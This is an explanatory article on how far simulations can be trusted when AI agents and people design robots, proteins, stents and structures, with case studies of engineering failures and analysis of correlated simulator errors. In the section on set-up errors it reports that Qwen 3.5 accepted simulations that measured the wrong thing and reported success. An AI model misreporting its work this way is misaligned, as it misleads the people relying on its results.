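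Open competitions also show what designers achieve when many teams choose their own methods. Shanehsazzadeh reports the results of six competitions run by the testing company Adaptyv Bio, counting only new proteins that weren't antibodies or short peptides. In total, 141 of 1,495 entries bound their targets, with success rates ranging from 1 of 106 for the enzyme 15-PGDH to 36 of 94 for TREM2. Anthropic's models did significantly better than the entrants on four of the six targets, but they had access to the published results of four of the competitions beforehand.

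### Successes without a count

In other fields, the published evidence is mostly a few designs that worked. Osman, Bottegoni and colleagues (2025), in *From In Silico to In Vitro*, used AI models to generate small molecules and docked them against the enzyme GSK-3β. They kept molecules whose docking scores were more than two standard deviations better than the average, then chose three for the laboratory based on their predicted poses and how practical they would be to make. They report confirmed activity, but three hand-picked molecules can't show how many of the other high scorers would have been active.

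In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described a neural network that predicts how a pattern of metal on a radio chip handles high-frequency signals. The group used the network to search for new designs, and the search produced irregular patterns that a human engineer would be unlikely to draw. The group had circuits manufactured and measured, and they worked. This should be a favourable case for simulation, since the equations for electromagnetic fields are well established and chip makers control the shape of the metal closely. But a few measured circuits aren't enough to show how often designs that pass in simulation fail when built, and Sengupta said that human designers still had to correct some of the method's mistakes.

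A material's measured properties can be compared with the values its designers asked for. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft presented MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, and used it to propose crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals. A partner laboratory made one of the proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. The tantalum and chromium atoms were also partly mixed instead of occupying separate positions as designed. Whether the crystal counts as a success depends on the use, since it would meet a requirement of at least 150 gigapascals but not one of at least 180.

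### Why the rates can't be compared

The table gives the results for which there are counts. "Worked" means that a robot crossed at least once or that a protein bound.

| Designs | Tried in simulation | Passed or selected | Built | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, first simulator | 22 designs | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Robots, improved simulator | 3,538 runs | 86 | 86 | 57 (66%) |
| Robots, redesigns at levels 1 and 2 | Not reported | 17 | 17 | 13 (76%) |
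| Binders, Anthropic's models | Not reported | 1,320 | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |
| Binders, six competitions | Not reported | Not reported | 1,495 | 141 (9%) |
| Binders, larger collection | Not reported | Not reported | 3,532 | 391 (11%) |

The robots had to meet a fixed standard, whereas Anthropic's models had to produce 30 designs for every target, however poor the best candidates were. The results therefore don't show that robot simulators are more than twice as reliable as protein predictors.

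The choice of problems affects the success rate at least as much. Of the designs from Anthropic's models, 65% bound for TREM2 and the next two most successful targets, compared with 2% for the three least successful. The designers and predictors were the same, so the study could have reported almost any rate between these two by choosing other targets. Likewise, RoboBuilder's rate would have been 42% if the tests had used only level-3 obstacles.

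The standard for "working" also differs between the robot and the proteins. The robot did its whole job once, on a course built to match the simulation. A protein counted as a binder if it gave a signal that grew with concentration, even if it bound only weakly, and nobody tested whether it had any useful effect. The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs both tested, so some of the apparent false passes may be measurement errors.

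Comparisons are safer within one study, where the problems and the definition of success are the same. RoboBuilder's improvement from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 is far too large to be chance. The two groups contained different designs, but the improved simulator also gave the right outcome for 20 of the first 22 designs, including most of those that had falsely passed. This is weaker evidence than the new builds because the simulator had been fitted to videos of those same 22 robots.

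### Benchmarks that stop at the simulator

Most benchmarks of AI engineering don't include building anything. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduces EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields, from circuits to control systems. In one task, a language model has to choose the thickness of a steel beam that carries two loads of 1,000 newtons. A program simulates the design and awards up to 100 points according to how many requirements it meets. Google's FEABench has language models solve physics problems using COMSOL, a commercial finite-element program, and compares their answers with reference solutions.

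Such tests cost little to run, are repeatable, and show whether a model can satisfy several requirements at once or operate an engineering program correctly. But their scoring assumes the simulated result is correct, so they can't measure how often designs that pass would fail when built. The beam task supplies the exact loads and the stiffness of the steel, so a model can't lose points because either figure is wrong. Judged by RoboBuilder's first simulator, the agents would have had fifteen successes.

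Another EngDesign task is to design a structure that minimises the highest stress in a square containing a sharp crack. The calculated stress at the tip of a loaded crack, like that at the bracket's sharp corner, does not converge as the mesh elements get smaller. If any solid material remains at the tip, the result therefore depends on the mesh that the benchmark's designers chose.

Protein designers face the same problem when they compare programs by the share of designs that pass a computed filter. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which introduces a program called Genie 3, uses such a filter and acknowledges its high false-positive rate. Researchers have checked the filter against laboratory results for proteins designed with older, physics-based methods, but it may be more or less reliable for a new program's designs. When Liu and colleagues took the top 1% of designs according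 to each of several predictors, the true binders in each group were largely different. A program could therefore rank higher or lower depending on which predictor is used.

Building the designs can also change how AI agents rank. Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks in RoboBuilder's simulator, with 24 of 30, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol with 23 each and Sonnet 5.5 with 16. On the real courses, before any redesigns, GPT-6 Astra led with 17 crossings, followed by Opus 5.5 with 15, GPT-6.1 Sol with 14 and Sonnet 5.5 with 11. The two-crossing gap between the top two could be chance, since each agent attempted each task only once. RoboBuilder's official ranking still uses the simulated results, and half of its combined score comes from the light and fast robots, which the team didn't build.

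## What went wrong when a simulation was trusted and the real object failed?

A false pass in RoboBuilder wasted about two hours of building work. Engineers have relied on false passes in much larger projects, and after some of the worst failures, investigators reconstructed the calculation and tested their explanation on real parts. People designed everything in the five cases below, with no AI system searching for high scores.

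| Case | What engineers concluded beforehand | What happened | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford arena roof, 1978 | The roof would carry the heaviest likely snow | It collapsed under about half that load | Wrong inputs; a warning measurement ignored |
| Sleipner A platform, 1991 | The concrete walls would withstand the water pressure | A wall broke and the structure sank | Poor mesh |
| Space shuttle Columbia, 2003 | The damage to the wing was no danger to the flight | The shuttle broke up and its crew died | Use outside the validation domain; output discounted |
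| Schiaparelli Mars lander, 2016 | The lander would swing only mildly under its parachute | It crashed | Missing physics; a wrong input |
| National Ignition Campaign, to 2012 | The fuel would ignite | It reached about a tenth of the required conditions | Inaccurate physics |

### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform with a hollow concrete base made up of 24 round cells, each 12 metres across. Each triangular gap where three cells met, called a tricell, was open at the top and filled with water once the base was deep enough. On 23 August 1991, a tricell wall broke while the contractor was lowering the base in a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck. Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991) reports that the structure, worth 1.3 billion kroner ($194 million), sank within minutes.

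The designers had calculated the forces in the concrete with NASTRAN, a widely used finite-element program. According to a summary based on a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the failure came from an inaccurate finite-element calculation that underestimated the shear stress in the walls by 47%, so the true stress was nearly twice the calculated one. Shear stress comes from forces that act to slide one slice of the wall past the next.

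A simple example shows how a mesh can cause an error this large. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 0.65 MPa. If a wall spans 4 metres between its supports, each metre of its height carries 2.6 million newtons. Half of that goes to each end, so the shear force is 1.3 million newtons at the supports and falls steadily to zero at the middle of the span. A program that divides the span into two elements and reports the shear at the centre of each will give half the true maximum. Sleipner's mesh was more elaborate, but a finer one should still have revealed the error, as with the bracket. A hand calculation like this one should have revealed it too, because the total load on the wall doesn't depend on the mesh.

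The designers also used the results to decide where the concrete needed steel. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the broken wall had no stirrups, the steel ties that help concrete resist shear, because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if certain other bars had been about half a metre longer. Ivar (1997), also of SINTEF, blames simultaneous errors in the analysis and the arrangement of the steel.

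According to the SINTEF summary, a more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65. This suggests the method could have given the right answer, though the analysts already knew what had happened. The physical evidence is stronger. According to Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the contractor commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause. Loading one such section before construction would probably have exposed the weak wall.

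### The Hartford roof

At 4.19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* puts the snow's weight at only half the design load. Nobody was hurt, but more than 5,000 people had been watching basketball there about six hours earlier.

The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of bars. A slender bar under compression buckles sideways at a load proportional to 1/L², where L is the length between braces. A brace in the middle of the bar halves L and makes the bar four times as strong. If the engineers' model includes that brace but the real bar lacks it, they will overestimate the bar's strength fourfold.

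Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, which draws on the 1978 investigation, reports that diagonal bars braced the top of the frame in the interior, but nothing stopped the edge bars from bending out of line. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020), the designers' software analysed only a simplified model of the frame and missed weak areas. Some bars were overloaded by more than 800%, and when they buckled, their load passed to other bars, which then buckled too.

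Construction provided a physical check on this calculation. The frame sagged about twice as far as the computer analysis had predicted, so the real roof was only about half as stiff as the model. The designers replied that some discrepancy was to be expected. Some usually is, but a factor of two is too large to dismiss without finding the cause. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) attributes much of the failure to overconfidence in the computer's results.

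### Columbia and the foam

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a formula called Crater:

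p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage. L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density, V is its speed at right angles to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had compared the Crater model with tests on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the team analysing the strike estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. At the speed the Board later used in its own test, a block that size would have about 21,000 joules of kinetic energy, and the largest test projectile would have about 53.

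The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within the formula's tested range. Only the diameter in the equation was outside it, at 6 inches instead of at most 2. For a given ratio of length to diameter, Crater makes the depth proportional to the diameter, so it predicts three times the depth at 6 inches as at 2, but nobody had tested whether that was right.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tiles' dense lower layer. The first reason was weak, since those tests had used small projectiles. But the engineers may have been right about the tiles, because foam that hit tiles at shallow angles did little damage in the Board's later tests.

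The fatal damage was to a panel on the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For these panels the engineers used a similar formula, which others had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through the panel, and in the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam wouldn't penetrate because it is less dense than ice. They did no further analysis of the panels, and the managers never heard a full account of the assumptions and uncertainties.

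Some of the engineers also wanted photographs of the wing, which might have shown the damage directly. Managers cancelled a request for military images within 90 minutes.

After the accident, the Board fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel from another shuttle at 777 feet per second (237 metres per second), making a hole about 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 centimetres). An earlier shot had only cracked a different panel, and that damage probably wouldn't have let in enough hot gas to do serious harm. The Board also aimed the shots to put the most load on the area under test. The shots therefore show that foam could make such a hole, but the main evidence of where it made one on the shuttle that was lost comes from the wreckage and sensor records. A test like this before the flight would have challenged the long-standing belief that foam was no threat to the panels.

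### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) craft meant to demonstrate a landing on Mars. *ExoMars 2016*, by ESA's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), summarises the inquiry into its crash on 19 October 2016. Engineers had checked the whole descent with a single simulator, which they ran many times with randomly varied conditions.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. At that speed, the canopy repeatedly narrows and widens, so its pull on the lander varies sharply. The simulator's parachute model left this effect out, and varying the other inputs could not make up for the omission. The inquiry found that this effect alone could explain why the lander rotated faster than its sensor could measure. Even without it, some simulated landers had rotated at more than 150 degrees per second, and the inquiry judged the margin above that rate inadequate.

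When the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit, the sensor raised a flag, and the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate for as long as the flag lasted. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its movements largely cancelled out. The estimated angle was soon wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

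The lander calculated its altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of its estimated tilt. At an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a lander 4 km above the ground would calculate an altitude of about −3.9 km. Schiaparelli released its parachute far too early and fired its landing engines for only three seconds. It then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

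The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. If the sensor's limit were 165 degrees per second, for example, the error would reach 165 degrees in one second but only 2.5 degrees in 15 milliseconds. After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved beyond its limit. Spinning it too fast on a test bench and timing the flag would have revealed the problem. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that simulations of the control system reproduced the failure once engineers gave them the faulty sensor data.

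The Schiaparelli project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the inquiry concluded that the test would not have revealed the violent motion, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. Wind-tunnel tests for earlier NASA missions, at speeds similar to Schiaparelli's, had already shown such motion.

The inquiry adds that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and nobody would have discovered the other faults. The landing would then have seemed to confirm a parachute model that was wrong, and ESA's next Mars lander was due to use a model based on it.

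### The National Ignition Campaign

At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outer layer of a fuel capsule and drive the rest inwards. The aim is ignition, when the fusion reaction releases more energy than it takes to start. Computer simulations had predicted that the facility would achieve ignition.

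The campaign to reach ignition ended on 30 September 2012 having reached about a tenth of the required conditions, according to Nuclear News (2013). A 2012 review for the US Department of Energy found no systematic problem with the lasers, but the targets didn't behave as the simulations had predicted. Less laser energy reached the capsule than expected, and its outer layer came off somewhat differently. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* adds that material began to mix inside the capsule sooner than the models predicted.

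The capsules usually produced five to ten times less fusion energy than two-dimensional simulations indicated, even though most other measurements matched fairly well.

Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* reports that Chris Deeney, of the agency that funds the facility, said the campaign's schedule had assumed the simulations were a good guide. He was not worried about the agency's nuclear weapons simulations, because it could check those against many past tests. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction is reasonable. Nobody had ignited a fuel capsule with lasers before, so there was no comparable record for checking the ignition simulations.

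GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2010 report by the US Congress's audit office, cites independent experts who thought the first attempt was unlikely to succeed. The wrong prediction mainly caused delay, since each laser shot was itself a physical test and nobody's safety depended on the prediction.

In 2016 the funding agency still questioned whether the facility could reach ignition in its existing form, according to the American Institute of Physics. In December 2022 a shot released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) credits two of the laboratory's simulation programs, Lasnex and HYDRA, with a role in ignition. By 2022, however, researchers had ten more years of measurements with which to correct their models, so the success doesn't show that the earlier predictions were nearly right.

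### Wings that broke near the required load

These five cases can't show how often trusting a simulation is a mistake, or which fault is the most dangerous, because nobody investigates a roof that holds as calculated. Finding a coarse mesh in half of all failed structures would mean little if half of the successful ones had a coarse mesh too, and hardly anyone checks those. Schiaparelli nearly succeeded despite its faulty parachute model.

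Tests to destruction give a fairer picture, since engineers plan them before they know the result. Airliner wings must withstand 150% of the highest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777, its first airliner designed entirely on computers, until they broke at 154%, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. Extra strength usually adds weight, so designers try not to exceed the requirement by much. The wings broke less than 3% above it, which suggests that the calculations were good, though the exact error depends on the breaking load Boeing had predicted.

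A small error can still produce a false pass when the margin is this thin. In a later test, the 777X's fuselage gave way at 148%, just short of the requirement, according to The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test*. The result counts as a failure, although the load was only about 4% below the load that broke the original 777's wings.

The Boeing 787's wings are made of layered composite instead of aluminium. An opinion piece in Aerospace Testing International describes how layers separated where the wings join the body, at loads well below 150% of the maximum expected in service. Boeing's models had not predicted this. The company found the weakness in a ground test, so nobody was hurt, but it had to redesign the joint.

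## Does agreement between independent simulators show that a design is sound?

One precaution against a faulty simulator is to run the design through a second one and accept it only if it passes both. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

Suppose each simulator passes 10% of bad designs. If their errors are independent, the second also passes 10% of the bad designs that got past the first, so only 1% of all bad designs pass both. If the two always err on the same designs, the second run changes nothing and 10% still pass. In general, if u is the share of bad designs that each simulator passes and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that passes both is

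u² + ρu(1 − u).

The table applies this to 1,000 designs, of which 50 are sound. For simplicity, every sound design passes both simulators.

| Correlation ρ | Bad designs that pass both | Share of joint passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 66% |

The errors of two simulators can have a correlation of 0.25 even if the simulators share no code. Suppose a tenth of the bad designs are deceptive, perhaps because they depend on physics that is hard to model. Each simulator passes 55% of the deceptive designs and 5% of the other bad ones, which again makes 10% overall. Even if the simulators' errors are independent within each group, about 30% of the deceptive designs and 0.25% of the rest will pass both simulators, or 3.25% of all bad designs.

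A third simulator of the same kind would reduce this to about 1.7%. Three simulators with fully independent errors would pass only 0.1%. The returns diminish because 93% of the bad designs that pass the first two simulators are deceptive, and a third passes most of those. An optimiser that has to pass both simulators will also tend to find deceptive designs, so a second simulator is a better check if the optimiser never uses it.

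### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked 28th version.

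Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to joint failures on only about 126 tests.

The same counts show how much a second program would have helped. A typical program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as if the programs failed independently, but still 54 times fewer failures than for one program alone. This corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.02 in the formula above. When errors are this rare, even a slight correlation greatly increases joint failures.

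About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The cosines of 0 and 0.5 degrees differ by only about 0.00004, so a program that rounds its numbers can mistake one angle for the other. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer looked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. Knight and Leveson think none of these faults came from the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

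The experiment covered a single problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the method objected to the experiment strongly enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the supporters needed independence to hold even for programs that almost never fail, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at that level of reliability.

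Language models have made it cheap to write a second version of a program, which used to double the cost, so the question has become practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model will presumably share some of its misunderstandings, so it would be worth counting how often they fail together before relying on a vote.

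### Different codes, same equations

Simulators that solve the same equations can give quite different answers. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) compared programs for seismic data processing, which turns echoes from underground rock into images, largely for oil and gas exploration. The field had about 15 large commercial packages from independent developers, according to the abstract in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). Hatton later wrote in *The T-Experiments* (1997) that the packages implemented the same algorithms and received the same input data.

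Hatton and Roberts found that the average disagreement between such programs grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, although scientists tend to assume that the programs are accurate to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. At that rate, results that depend on 40,000 lines would differ by about 10%. The disagreement wasn't random, so averaging the packages' results wouldn't reliably remove it. The industry had better-than-average quality standards and substantial test data, and a customer with only one package would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

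Codes for density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's energy from its electrons, now agree much better than they used to. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, published in Science in 2016, compared 15 codes on crystals of 71 chemical elements. The codes used 40 ways of representing the atoms or the electrons, and calculated how each crystal's energy changes as it expands or shrinks. Recent codes differed from one another about as much as high-precision experiments do, though older methods agreed less well. Gryn'ova (2023) describes a later comparison on 960 crystal structures, including oxides as well as pure elements.

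Agreement between the codes is good evidence that the programmers wrote them correctly. But every code in the 2016 comparison used the same approximation, the PBE exchange-correlation functional, so their agreement is no evidence that PBE is accurate.

Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2012), in *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*, had already measured the functional's error separately from the differences between codes. They compared two widely used codes with a third, highly accurate one, using the same functional in all three. The two codes differed from the third by 1.9 and 3.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, about a tenth of the typical difference between calculation and experiment. An error bar based on the spread between codes would therefore be about ten times too small.

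Airflow simulations can share an error in the same way. At the 2024 workshop, the averaged-flow entries predicted false patches of separation behind the slat brackets.

### Five physics engines and a robot arm

Robot simulators differ more from one another, because each physics engine, the part that calculates motion and contact, simplifies collisions and friction in its own way. In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared five engines with recordings of a real robot arm. In two of the ten tasks the arm only moved, and in the other eight it also pushed a wooden or plastic object. The error was the simulated wrist's average distance from its real path plus, in the pushing tasks, the distance between the object's simulated and real final positions.

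Collins and colleagues tuned 31 settings of each engine, such as friction and motor speed, to reduce this error. No engine was best on every task. Newton did best when the arm moved without an object, PyBullet on three of the four tasks with rolling objects, and ODE on the two with small blocks. Older versions of Bullet, the engine inside PyBullet, did best on the other three tasks. Collins and colleagues measured these errors on the same recordings they used for tuning, so errors on a new task may be larger.

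Before tuning, PyBullet's error on one rolling task was 503, while the other four engines had errors between 0.597 and 0.610. Tuning reduced PyBullet's error to 0.055, so the other four errors had been about eleven times as large as a well-tuned engine's. Anyone comparing the untuned engines would have noticed the problem with PyBullet, but might have trusted the other four because they agreed. It seems likely that all four put the object in the same wrong place, though their similar errors don't prove it. All four ran inside the same simulator, V-REP, with a default time step about twelve times as long as PyBullet's.

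Counting the engines that agree can also overstate the evidence, because three of the five are versions of Bullet and could form a majority on their own.

### A stent checked in a second model

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to designing a stent in one engine and checking it in another, which Collins and colleagues did not do. A stent is a small tube of metal mesh that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A surgeon's team crimps it onto a balloon, moves it into place and inflates the balloon, which bends the zigzag struts open at their corners, called crowns. This stent is made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less stretching than the alloys in permanent stents.

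GPT-6 Astra redesigned the stent and could change about 1,650 values in its computer-aided design (CAD) model. It could run 15 simulations, including one of the original stent, and each took about two hours. It aimed to lower the 90th percentile of the permanent strain in the 60 crowns. Compared with the original, the new stent could not be narrower inside once expanded, shorten more during expansion, or use more metal.

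The agent usually gave whole groups of crowns the same shape instead of adjusting 1,650 values one by one, so a typical design took only 27 to 40 values to describe. Its first round of three designs produced most of the gain, and its thirteenth design lowered the strain by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. When Starostina and colleagues built a new CAD model and mesh of practically the same design, the strain was 0.1088. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, lowered the strain by 10% from the same starting point with the same number of simulations.

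The search model could run each simulation in two hours only because it left a lot out. It simulated the expansion and the slight springing back afterwards, but not the crimping, and it had no equations for damage. Dirk Steglich and Jacques Besson had earlier developed a fuller model that follows the whole process from crimping to the balloon's release. It accounts for how magnesium responds when a load reverses, and for the tiny holes that grow and join up as the metal tears. One run took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for the agent's.

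Starostina and colleagues checked one design in the fuller model, which the agent never saw. The design came from earlier sessions, when they were developing the method, and was not the one with the 32% gain. Its results were mixed but mostly good compared with the original stent.

| Measure | Agent's design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Crown strain in the search model | 25% lower |
| Crown strain in the fuller model | 14% lower |
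| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 63% lower |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 8.6% instead of 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | About 16% higher |

Both strain figures refer to the 90th percentile of the crowns. They probably differ mainly because of crimping, which bends the crowns closed before the balloon bends them open. The fuller model adds up the strain from both steps, but the agent had worked only on the expansion. After crimping and release alone, its design had about 12% less strain than the original, which would pull the total improvement below 25%.

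There are other possible reasons. The fuller model used a different magnesium alloy, and a design chosen for its score in one model may have scored well partly because of that model's errors. Because the alloy and the physics both changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The last two rows of the table show that a search can worsen properties that nobody scores. The agent spread the strain away from its peaks, which pushed more of the metal past the point where the holes begin to join. Neighbouring crown tips also touched when the stent was fully crimped. The search model couldn't have detected this because it didn't simulate crimping.

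The second model was still a real test of the design, and the improvement held. It used different equations and material data from the first model, and the agent had no opportunity to exploit it. The two models were not entirely separate, since Steglich, who ran the check, works at the same institute as most of the team and supplied the original stent. One design also can't show how often such improvements hold in a second model, and Starostina and colleagues say that the check can't establish such gains in general. They don't report building the stent. GPT-6 Astra likewise wrote in its final summary of its later design that the simulations were "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

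### When the set-up is wrong

People wrote the set-up for the stent simulation, including the loads, the material and the quantities to measure. In a separate experiment, Starostina and colleagues had six language models write the whole set-up for a simpler problem, choosing the widths of a bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled. The right answer, a uniform bar, was known beforehand.

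Five of the six models produced a working set-up in most of their sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In five others the simulation never ran, so the failure was obvious. In the remaining three, Qwen 3.5 accepted a set-up that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. One used a material that can't deform permanently, another had a pulling force of zero, and the third recorded no strain. Starostina and colleagues describe this as a problem with weaker models, though all three cases came from Qwen 3.5.

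A second simulator wouldn't catch a mistake in the set-up if it received the same set-up. If the set-up leaves out the force on a bar, for example, two accurate programs will both calculate that the bar doesn't stretch. The second check is worth more if someone else prepares its inputs from the original requirements, without seeing the first set-up. Even then, both people may misread an unclear requirement in the same way.

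### Which differences matter most?

When two simulators disagree about a design by more than their known numerical error, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, and both may be wrong, as with the untuned physics engines. Rejecting every disputed design is safe but wasteful, because if each simulator passes 95% of sound designs and their errors are independent, about 10% of sound designs will fail at least one. It is usually better to find out why the results differ, since the cause may be a fault that affects many other designs.

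Agreement makes only some errors less likely, and which ones depends on how the simulators differ.

| What differs | Errors it can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Programming mistakes | Mistakes that most programmers make; wrong equations |
| Mesh or numerical method | Inaccurate solutions | Wrong equations or inputs |
| Equations | Missing or badly approximated physics | Physics missing from both; wrong inputs |
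| Measured data and inputs | Wrong constants, loads or dimensions | Physics missing from both |

Checking an optimised design on a different mesh can show that the improvement is smaller than it first appeared. Starostina and colleagues also ran Tosca on a plate with a hole, using the coarse mesh that comes with the program, and it cut the highest stress at the edge of the hole from 162.3 to 95.5 MPa. On a mesh with six times as many elements around the hole, the same two shapes had stresses of 171.6 and 109.4 MPa. The coarse mesh had understated the stress by about 5% for the original hole and 13% for the optimised one. The second error was larger because Tosca had created a sharp step that the coarse mesh couldn't resolve. The new shape was still an improvement, but it reduced the highest stress by 36% instead of 41%.

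But engineers can change the mesh without a second program, and widely used programs have had many users to find their bugs. So for a design from an established simulator, different equations and independently measured data are usually the most useful things a second simulator can add. Another program based on the same parachute model would probably also have passed the Schiaparelli lander. Ten separately written programs could all pass the vibrating bracket if none of them modeled crack growth.

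For a new simulator, particularly one that an AI system has just written, a second version by a different author is a good way to find mistakes, because nobody has much reason to trust the original code yet. For an established simulator, a second model with different physics is better. It can be slow, since it has to run only on the few designs that the search selects. Errors that all the available models share will show up only in a physical test.

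## How many physical tests are needed, and which designs should be built?

Engineers don't have time to build every design that passes in simulation, so they have to choose which ones to test. The most informative physical tests are holdout tests, whose results engineers didn't use to tune the simulator or choose the design.

Suppose an engineer builds ten robots, each of which crosses its course half the time. She runs each one ten times and keeps the best. On average, that robot will have crossed 7.4 times out of ten, but it will cross only about five times in its next ten runs. Because she used the same physical tests to choose the robot, good luck inflates its record, just as a simulator's errors would inflate the score of a design chosen in simulation. Ten fresh runs of the chosen robot would give an unbiased estimate.

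Tuning spoils a test in a similar way. A program fitted to one bracket's measured sag will match that measurement even if its predictions for other brackets are badly wrong.

### How a hidden test leaks

A holdout can lose its value even if the designer never sees it. Machine-learning developers set aside some data as a holdout and often check many versions of a model against it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that each result can influence the next version, so the model may gradually fit the holdout too. Their earlier *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) finds clear evidence of this in competitions run by the company Kaggle, by comparing scores on a reused test set with scores on one used only once.

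Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, works out how large a reused holdout has to be. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the measured average should overstate the true one by at most r, with 95% confidence. It is enough to have

n = [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20] / (2r²)

independent tests in the holdout, where k is the number of yes-or-no answers the designer has received about it. For r = 0.1, that is about 180 tests if the designer has learned nothing. Each answer adds about 35, so a designer who has heard ten times whether the latest version beat the previous best needs a holdout of about 530. If the designer instead sees three full-precision scores in each of ten rounds, the number rises to about 67,000. These figures protect against any possible designer, and most designers would do less damage.

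Dwork and colleagues also describe a way to make a holdout last longer, using a program that compares the score on the open data with the score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program reports only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The guarantee requires a large holdout, so the method suits data sets better than a workshop with twenty prototypes. For the workshop, it is simpler to run new tests after the designer has finished, and to stop counting a test as a holdout once anybody has acted on its result.

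### Winners that fail on hidden conditions

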